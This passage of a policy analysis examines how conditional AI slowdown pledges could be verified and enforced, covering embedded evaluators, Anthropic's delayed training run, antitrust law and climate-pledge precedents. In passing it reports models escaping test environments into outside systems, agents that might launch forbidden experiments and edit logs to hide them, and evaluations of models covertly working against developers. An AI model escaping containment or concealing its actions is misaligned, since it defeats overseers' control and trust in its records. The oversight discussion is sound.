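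OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. The table draws on Mother Jones and on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
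| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry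 it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for conditional pledges. METR's team at Anthropic can publish findings about the company's practices, so it could report a broken promise that nobody had asked it to look for. OpenAI presented its programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which called only for independent assessments, so the programme may well satisfy the accord and still fall short of what Altman promised.

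Narrow assignments have an advantage, because six specialists who spend four months on deception may learn more about it than six generalists who try to follow a whole company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or roughly 880 for each METR evaluator. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people can't audit a frontier developer and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

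The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem. Three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Who pays, and who reads the findings

METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, so Anthropic can't punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee. METR's funds come from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

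Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, and it is hard to see how Faculty could meet them. thezvi writes that Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence.

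Even an independently funded evaluator depends on the company for future access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its reliance on good working relationships had influenced its conduct. It had offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity, and had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. These decisions came before the embedded arrangements began, but the dependence remains.

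The companies say their limits are mainly to protect trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that the information needed to judge a model's risks is sometimes valuable intellectual property. The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

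Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are more restrictive. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a supposedly postponed run has already begun, but Apollo can't find the run in the records it may see and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

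A rival whose pledge depends on a trigger needs different information from a reader worried about risk. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, which could include the start date and size of a training run. A pledge could address this by having the evaluator publish a single finding, such as "no run above the agreed size began before 1 March". None of the arrangements announced by early December 2026 appears to give an evaluator that task.

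### The winter delay as a test

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run shows how much outsiders can confirm when a company reports its own restraint. Amodei's paragraph about the delay, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives only the months of the old and new start dates. The delay could therefore have been anywhere from the minimum of six weeks (20 November to 1 January) to 13 weeks (1 November to 31 January).

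The other main document is Anthropic's share prospectus of late October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the prospectus attributed a delay in pretraining a new frontier model to the need for stronger protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property. This is probably the delay Amodei described, although that run was due in November, so an October prospectus could only have announced the postponement in advance.

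The two accounts are compatible, since a company can postpone a run for security and slow the frontier as a result, but they differ in emphasis. The prospectus told investors that the delay was a precaution against theft. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but treating pacing as something the whole industry would have to do together. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly added a second reason for the delay, the quality of the model's alignment, and presented it as a step towards pacing.

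Outsiders also have to consider ordinary reasons for a January start. One reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic might also be waiting for new hardware. It said in its prospectus that it expected to receive the last of the capacity it is renting from SpaceXAI in December, after which it will pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company might reasonably delay a large run until those chips arrive. But Anthropic may intend them for customers, so the timing is only a reason to ask whether the chips explain the January date.

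| Part of the claim | Public evidence in early December 2026 | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The run was due in November | Amodei's essay and, indirectly, the prospectus | Schedules and chip reservations that predate the decision |
| It will not start before January | Amodei's statement | Job logs for November, December and January |
| Security and alignment were the reasons | The essay; the prospectus mentions security | Papers that managers saw when they decided |
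| Smaller-scale research continued | Press reports | Compute totals from before and after the decision |

METR's team might already have access to some of this. If the team confirmed the original date from documents written before the decision, that would rule out the most cynical reading, which is that Anthropic described an ordinary gap between runs in flattering terms.

Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The same prospectus described four models that had got out of their test environments and into outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic attributed these incidents to an error that had left the test environment connected to the internet. The timing doesn't contradict Amodei, but managers' papers would show whether the incidents influenced the decision to delay.

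### Fourteen days

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic observes the wait, but an embedded evaluator could if given the date training ended, the log of later jobs, and a list of the models Anthropic had decided did not advance the frontier.

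A single job log from day three could prove a breach, but proving compliance requires complete records for all 14 days. Those records may be unreliable if AI agents run many of the jobs, because an agent that launched a forbidden experiment and could edit the log could remove most of the evidence. METR warned in October that AI systems may cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure.

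Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to shorten the wait or define it in its own favor. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. Waiting fourteen days is a small sacrifice by comparison, so the company may well comply. A promise to wait 90 days would create far more pressure to distort the records.

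### Whistleblowers and compulsory disclosure

Jacob Young, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, expected someone inside Anthropic to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Whether anyone would depends partly on how many people knew. If *n* people knew of a breach and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is above 99 per cent for 100 people but about 23 per cent for five. A large pretraining run probably involves enough people for a secret start to come out, but a handful of researchers using a new model on day ten might escape notice.

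The chances are not really independent, because one dismissal can frighten everybody at once. OpenAI recently fired three safety employees who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

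Contracts can also keep employees from speaking out. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped clauses that required employees to remain silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This removed a financial threat but gave no one the right to disclose trade secrets. A pledge could help by naming the evaluator as someone to whom staff may report suspected breaches, and by promising not to punish staff who do.

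California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, goes some way towards this. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents mainly by deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control, so starting a training run early would not count. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, so a rival could not use them as evidence that a trigger had occurred.

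Compulsory disclosure can still bring out facts that companies have not volunteered. Anthropic's prospectus described four escapes from test environments that, according to NDTV, were previously undisclosed. Anthropic was legally required to describe material risks to investors, and the prospectus does so over about 94 pages. However, documents written for a regulator can be thinner than those a company uses itself, a risk that thezvi sees in Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53.

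In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which no evaluator can do, though it may take years. If California wins or settles, a court could also appoint a monitor inside the company. Unlike OpenAI's present assessors, the monitor would report to a judge, and OpenAI could not end the arrangement or choose which employees the monitor met. But the court's order would determine what the monitor checked, and an order about loss of control might not cover a promise to slow down.

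### Whether a government did its part

A developer whose pledge depends on a government's conduct also needs a way to check that conduct. If the trigger is a statute, anyone can read it, but much of what governments do about AI is less visible. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but it kept the resulting framework private, which displeased smaller AI developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A developer that was not at the meeting could not tell whether a pledge triggered by "a federal framework for frontier models" had come into force.

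Government testing is also only partly visible. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Suppose one company promises early access on condition that the government tests every rival equally thoroughly. The company would know how CAISI had tested its own model, but the total wouldn't show how many tests each rival had faced or how hard they were. To show that the condition had been met, CAISI would have to publish a list of the tests each company had undergone, or certify that they were equivalent.

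Promises about the testing body may depend on politics. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to direct CAISI, after four days. A company that had made its pledge conditional on "an independent federal evaluator" would then have had to decide whether that condition was still met. It would be easier to check whether the director has a term of office fixed by law than whether the evaluator is independent.

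A developer can check a procurement promise only partly from its own accounts. If an agency promises to buy only from companies that admit evaluators, a compliant company can see its own orders but not any secret contracts with a rival that refuses evaluators. A contract's announced value can also mislead, because an agency might announce a contract worth up to $200 million and then order $5 million of services. To prevent this, a drafter should make the trigger depend on money spent by a certain date.

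Diplomatic effort is even harder to verify. A government that promises to "seek an agreement with China" might try sincerely and fail, or hold two meetings for show, so nobody can infer its effort from the result. A government could instead pledge acts that leave a public trace, such as appointing a negotiator, delivering a draft text or issuing a joint statement on a particular question.

### Washington and Beijing

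In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. However, the channel confirms very little for a company that fears Chinese competition. It can establish that one government told the other about an incident, and when, but not that no other incident took place or that any Chinese developer has slowed down.

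A lack of reports on the channel is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in China in a given year, and a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would report one. If the year passes without a report, the chance that an incident happened falls only to about 15 per cent (0.14/0.94). It would fall below 5 per cent only if Beijing reported about four incidents in five. The channel can become more informative over time if each side reports incidents that the other has already detected, since the other can then judge how candid those reports are.

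The dialogue could do more for a future pledge than the hotline, because officials can use it to agree on what counts as an incident or a frontier model. Without common definitions, the two governments could each honour a promise as they understood it and still accuse the other of cheating. Talks can't replace inspection, however. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, but they verified compliance with their first treaties limiting strategic weapons, signed in 1972, through "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other intelligence equipment.

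Intelligence agencies would probably also do much of the checking between the United States and China. They can look for undeclared data centres, intercept messages and recruit people inside a company without the other state's permission. They would probably be better at locating a building than at judging whether the researchers inside have found a more efficient way to train a model. They can also be badly wrong, as American agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

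The speed of detection also matters. Amodei estimated that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the agencies needed four months to detect and confirm a secret training run, a company that had paused would have two to eight months left to respond, and less if it took time to restart.

An American developer can't easily use what intelligence agencies find. The evidence may be secret, and publishing it could expose a source. Officials could brief employees with security clearances, but those employees could not tell shareholders or the public why the company had resumed training. The company would also be relying on a government that might want it to keep training regardless of what China was doing.

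A pledge could therefore take effect when a named official publicly certifies that the foreign state is complying. American law set a similar condition in 1985, when the Pressler Amendment made most American aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Everyone could see whether the president had signed. Presidents signed every year until 1990, when George H. W. Bush declined and most of the aid stopped. Critics argued that officials had played down intelligence about Pakistan's progress in the earlier certificates because the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

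## Antitrust law and the legal force of a pledge

A president could certify to American developers that China had stopped training, but that would not make it legal for them to stop together. American antitrust law treats an agreement between rivals to limit output much like price-fixing. A developer that pledges to pause only if its rivals do therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by pausing on its own.

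Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se* and condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause has that form because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight add that a limit on the quality or pace of production could count too.

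Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be allowed to argue that the pause made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction.

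### From lone restraint to agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so the same slowdown can be lawful or unlawful depending on how the companies arrived at it.

- **Unilateral restraint.** Anthropic postponed its winter pretraining run without waiting for a rival's promise. Section 1 does not forbid this.
- **Parallel restraint.** Imagine that Google read about the delay and, for its own reasons, postponed a run too. Each company would know what the other was doing, but each would have decided alone. Courts generally allow this.
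- **Agreement.** If the two companies promised each other not to start a run before March, section 1 would apply, whether or not they put the promise in writing.

A conditional pledge can blur the line between parallel conduct and an agreement. To prove an agreement from parallel conduct, plaintiffs look for behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A company that says "we will slow if you slow" helps them by admitting that it would not slow alone. If a rival then slows, plaintiffs can call that an acceptance.

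Verifying a pledge adds to the evidence that developers have an agreement. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same pricing software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels knowingly pooled nonpublic data and followed the software's recommendations against their own interests. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025, so the law is unsettled. An auditor who collected job records from five developers and told each whether the others had slowed would resemble the software in some ways, though the auditor would report on compute rather than prices. Felstead sees the same difficulty in any serious pause, since the commitment, verification and penalties for cheating that make it work also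 prove that an agreement exists.

If no rival responds, there is no agreement and section 1 does not apply. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can pursue an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with investors to offer its only rival a truce in a price war. Valassis had indicated that it would resume the war if the rival did not reciprocate. The company settled the case. A pledge to pause if others pause is similar in that it also depends on what rivals do. The FTC would have a much weaker case against an essay that gives safety reasons and asks the government to supervise, and it does not appear to have brought an invitation-to-collude case over an AI pledge.

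Pledges conditional on a law carry less antitrust risk, because American courts protect companies that petition the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. A company that says "We will slow once Congress requires it of everyone" is asking Congress, rather than its rivals, to act.

### The slowdown lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (xAI) on 18 September 2026. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent subscribers nationwide. Their central claim, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), is that the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. They allege that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his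 essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with him.

The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous and do not object to a company that slows down by itself or asks for regulation. They argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they also cite July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter as evidence of coordination. Its signatories had explained why the industry needed to coordinate by describing intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

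The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. None of the three replies set a date or an amount for any slowdown, and Altman's one concrete promise, to admit evaluators, does not limit output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they were harmed. In a separate case this year, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Subscribers who received new Claude models in November may likewise struggle to show that they would otherwise have had better ones. Their best chance is probably to find stronger evidence of an agreement in the companies' private messages.

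SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate the company from the suit. By early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on whether the public statements could amount to an agreement.

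Company lawyers worry about a weak antitrust case partly because successful plaintiffs recover three times their loss. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. The companies would face years of litigation even if they won.

### Four ways to get permission

In September, Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies or at least grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

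| Route | What it requires | What it protects against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress orders developers to slow, or exempts defined agreements | All antitrust suits that its terms cover | Congress has passed none |
| Business review letter | Companies submit a specific plan before they start | A suit by the agency that approves the plan | Customers and states can still sue |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A presidential finding and close government supervision | Federal and state antitrust claims | Probably not consumer-protection claims |
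| Government mandate | Legal authority to give the order | Claims that obeying it was a conspiracy | Existing powers may not stretch to a slowdown |

In Felstead's view, the cleanest solution would be a statute ordering developers to stop at a set level of capability, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. An antitrust exemption would leave the companies to decide whether to slow down, so pledges would still matter.

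The term "waiver" is misleading because neither the Justice Department nor the FTC can create an antitrust exemption that Congress has not enacted. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that such guidance governs only the agency's own enforcement, though courts may find it persuasive. A letter approving Amodei's plan would not have prevented the subscribers from suing. According to Just Security, these procedures often take months, which is slow for companies that want to respond to a new danger.

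Companies can't rely on general guidelines either. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and *The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reported in July that they were working on new ones. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces damages for joint research ventures that register with the government. Holland & Knight thinks the Act offers only partial protection, and it is poorly suited to a joint decision to do less research.

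Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers companies more protection from antitrust claims. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence, and officials then develop a voluntary agreement with the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that a government sponsor must call or approve every meeting held to carry out the agreement, and that participants must keep records and show them to the Attorney General and the FTC on request. A company that followed the rules and the agreement, and did not set out to break antitrust law, has a defence in court. Congress replaced an earlier blanket immunity with this defence in 1975.

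The government has used section 708 several times to help companies produce more. It used the law for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the U.S. Department of Justice has approved agreements to secure the supply of nuclear fuel. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that munitions suppliers could use it to "essentially collude" on ways to raise production (Breaking Defense, 2026). The section's full heading in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* also mentions the "expansion of production capacity and supply". An agreement to hold back a technology would therefore be novel, but the required finding concerns threats to defence, and a swarm of agents that could seize the internet might qualify as one. Trump has rejected calls to restrain AI, so he seems unlikely to make that finding.

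A mandate would need legal authority too. The Defense Production Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. According to Lawfare, the government used this power in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper. A president might try to ration compute similarly, for example by reserving it for inference, and developers would probably challenge the order in court. An official request alone does not confer antitrust immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* that oil companies gained no immunity from federal officials' knowledge or approval of their scheme, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and the companies had not followed that procedure.

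That precedent suggests that the White House Accord's provision for regular meetings gives the six signatories no antitrust protection. The accord does not appear to be a section 708 agreement. The companies can probably discuss audit methods at these meetings with little legal risk. If they discussed release dates or training schedules and then all slowed down, plaintiffs would have a record of who met and when, and the president's signature would not be a defence.

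### An obstacle or a pretext

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reports that Anthropic told the government as early as 2024 that unclear antitrust rules hindered cooperation on safety. He argues that fear of a lawsuit can discourage useful work even when it is legal. His examples are joint safety testing, sharing incident reports, pooling compute for safety research, and pauses. The Mercatus Center, a free-market American research centre, proposes safe harbours and rule-of-reason treatment for coordination on standards and safety testing.

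Critics suspect that the largest companies want permission to form a cartel. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leaders from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. ProMarket warns that a private league of AI companies, formed to protect the world from a danger they created, could itself violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

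Some officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Miller finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

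These reassurances fit some kinds of cooperation much better than others. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. A developer could rely on that reasoning to warn a rival about a new way of stealing weights, but could hardly use it to justify an agreement on when both would train their next models. The critics are right that most safety work needs no exemption, but a joint pause might need one, as Felstead argues. A narrow law allowing supervised pauses would answer both concerns better than the broad exemption the companies reportedly sought, because officials could reject a plan that also protected prices or kept out new competitors.

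### Who could hold a promisor to its word

A lawful pledge may still be unenforceable. A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is whatever each side gives in return for the other's promise. Anthropic's June statement is probably not an offer. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down" if others did, which is a prediction rather than a promise, and it did not address the statement to anyone who could accept.

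Courts can enforce a conditional promise, such as a fire insurer's promise to pay if there is a fire. But a promise is illusory, and creates no contract, if the promisor remains free to decide whether to perform. "If Developers B and C pause" is a real condition because Developer A can't decide what they do. "If we judge that we have a significant lead" is closer to illusory, though courts often enforce such promises by requiring the promisor to judge honestly.

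Rivals could provide consideration by exchanging promises to pause, but a binding contract would also be evidence of the agreement that section 1 may forbid. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so without legal protection from Congress or the president, developers will find it hard to write a joint pause that is both enforceable and lawful. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

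A government can avoid part of this trap by paying for the pledge under a contract. An agency could buy access to a developer's models and require the developer to wait 60 days before using new ones for capabilities research. A developer that falsely certified that it had complied in order to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

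Promises of free compute have a different weakness, which is that the recipient usually gives nothing in return. English courts do not normally enforce a promised gift unless the donor made the promise in a deed, a formal legal document. American courts sometimes enforce one if the recipient reasonably relied on it, for instance by hiring researchers to use the compute. NVIDIA warned that delivery of its gift to Britain might differ from its expectations, which would make it harder to argue that such reliance was reasonable.

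### Misleading customers and investors

People who never received a promise may still be able to sue over a misleading statement. In November 2026 a federal judge let customers pursue claims for breach of contract and deceptive advertising over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" on its more expensive subscriptions. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that Anthropic pointed to explanations elsewhere on its website, but the judge found them too far removed from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case at that stage. A developer that advertised "we pause when it isn't safe" and put the escape clause in an appendix might face a similar claim. It would have a better defence if the pledge appeared only in a policy document that few subscribers read before paying.

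Investors have a stronger position when a false statement appears in a prospectus. If Anthropic's prospectus contained an important false statement about its delayed training run, people who bought the shares could sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They would still need to have lost money, and a company that secretly trained faster than it said might well become more valuable. Securities law therefore gives a developer a reason to describe its restraint accurately, but does not require restraint. A successful suit would pay shareholders without forcing the company to pause training.

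In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits allege the companies violated the state's unfair competition law, chiefly by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property. The claim does not rest on any pledge. Subscribers are also suing four of the five companies, alleging that they agreed to slow down.

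### Turning a pledge into a legal duty

California's SB 53 already gives some pledges legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A promise about rivals would become enforceable if the company put it in the framework. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for SB 53, so the state may not be able to enforce the company's commitments about competitors. A developer can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

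Regulators have more power over anyone who needs something from them, as the UAE needed chip licences. A licence to run a large data centre could require the operator to admit evaluators or report how it divides its compute. Settlements can also impose conditions. When twelve states agreed in September to end their challenge to the merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery, the companies accepted binding commitments on cinema releases and production spending. Legal 500 reports that certain failures to meet them could lead to a forced sale of assets. California could seek similar terms in its suit against OpenAI.

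### When a government makes the promise

A government's promise depends heavily on the legal form it takes, because that decides what a later administration must do to withdraw it.

| Form | How a later administration can withdraw it |
|---|---|
| Statement or voluntary accord | By announcing a new policy, or by ignoring the old one |
| Executive order | By a new order, as when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025 |
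| Regulation | Usually by proposing a new rule, taking comments and giving reasons that a court can review |
| Contract | By ending it and paying whatever compensation is due |
| Statute | Only by persuading Congress to change it |

Export rules are largely exempt from the usual procedure for regulations, so the Commerce Department could withdraw the UAE's easier access to chips about as quickly as it granted it. A contract may offer more protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court held in *Winstar* that the government could owe damages when Congress changed rules that officials had promised banks by contract. But most federal contracts let the government terminate for convenience and pay only for work already done. Agencies also can't normally commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, which limits any promise to fund safety compute for ten years.

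The developer may suffer a loss that compensation doesn't cover. If it pauses for six months because the government has promised to negotiate with China, and a new president calls off the talks, the developer can't recover the lead it gave up. A careful drafter would end the developer's duty as soon as the government stops performing, or require the government to perform first.

Antitrust protection can end in the same way. The draft COVID-19 agreement under section 708 covered only what a company did as a participant and with officials' approval. If a later administration ended a similar agreement for AI, developers would probably keep their defence for any pausing they had done under it. They would have no such defence if they then agreed among themselves to continue the pause, so each company would have to decide alone when to resume training.

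## Why many conditional pledges never take effect

A lawful, enforceable pledge can still accomplish nothing because its trigger never occurs. As of early December 2026, Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only pledge between frontier developers whose trigger had publicly been met.

People who study or criticise these pledges offer six main explanations. Several can be true of the same pledge, but the evidence for each would be different.

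| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| The trigger needs everyone | Most trigger actors have acted, and one or two holdouts block the pledge |
| Nobody can verify the trigger | Pledges with visible triggers take effect and similar ones with hidden triggers do not; better monitoring revives a stalled pledge |
| Nobody may declare it met | The evidence is public, and the parties still argue about whether it counts |
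| The cost grows as the trigger nears | The promisor praises the promise while the trigger is remote and weakens it as the trigger approaches |
| Governments change or refuse | The pledge stalls or revives after an election, while its cost and the evidence stay much the same |
| The promisor expected the condition never to be met | The promisor does nothing to bring the trigger about, and adds a new condition if the old one is met |

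Most AI pledges are too recent to test fairly. Anthropic's offer to slow down alongside its competitors was about six months old in early December. Governments have made conditional promises about emissions and nuclear weapons for much longer, and the outcomes of some are known.

### Europe's offer of 30 per cent

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30 per cent cut if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

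Other governments made similar offers around the time of the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. Norway promised a 30 per cent cut in emissions, or 40 per cent as part of a global agreement. Australia promised 5 per cent below its 2000 level, and up to 25 per cent if others did enough. Japan's offer of 25 per cent depended on every major economy joining a fair and effective agreement. The United States offered about 17 per cent below its 2005 level, which was only about 4 per cent below 1990, subject to a climate bill that the Senate never passed. In May 2010 the European Commission concluded that the conditions for the EU's 30 per cent target had clearly not been met, and the EU never adopted that target for 2020.

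The EU's offer to raise its emissions-reduction target from 20 to 30 per cent stalled while its cost was falling, so rising cost does not explain the failure. The Commission estimated in 2010 that the recession had reduced the annual cost of the 20 per cent target from €70 billion to €48 billion. It put the cost of the 30 per cent target at €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the 20 per cent target had been expected to cost when the EU adopted it. Poor verification does not explain the failure either, since developed countries published their targets and yearly emissions.

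The refusal of other governments, above all the United States, explains more. The American offer was too far below the European one to count as "comparable" under almost any definition. If it had been closer, the meaning of the word could have caused a long dispute.

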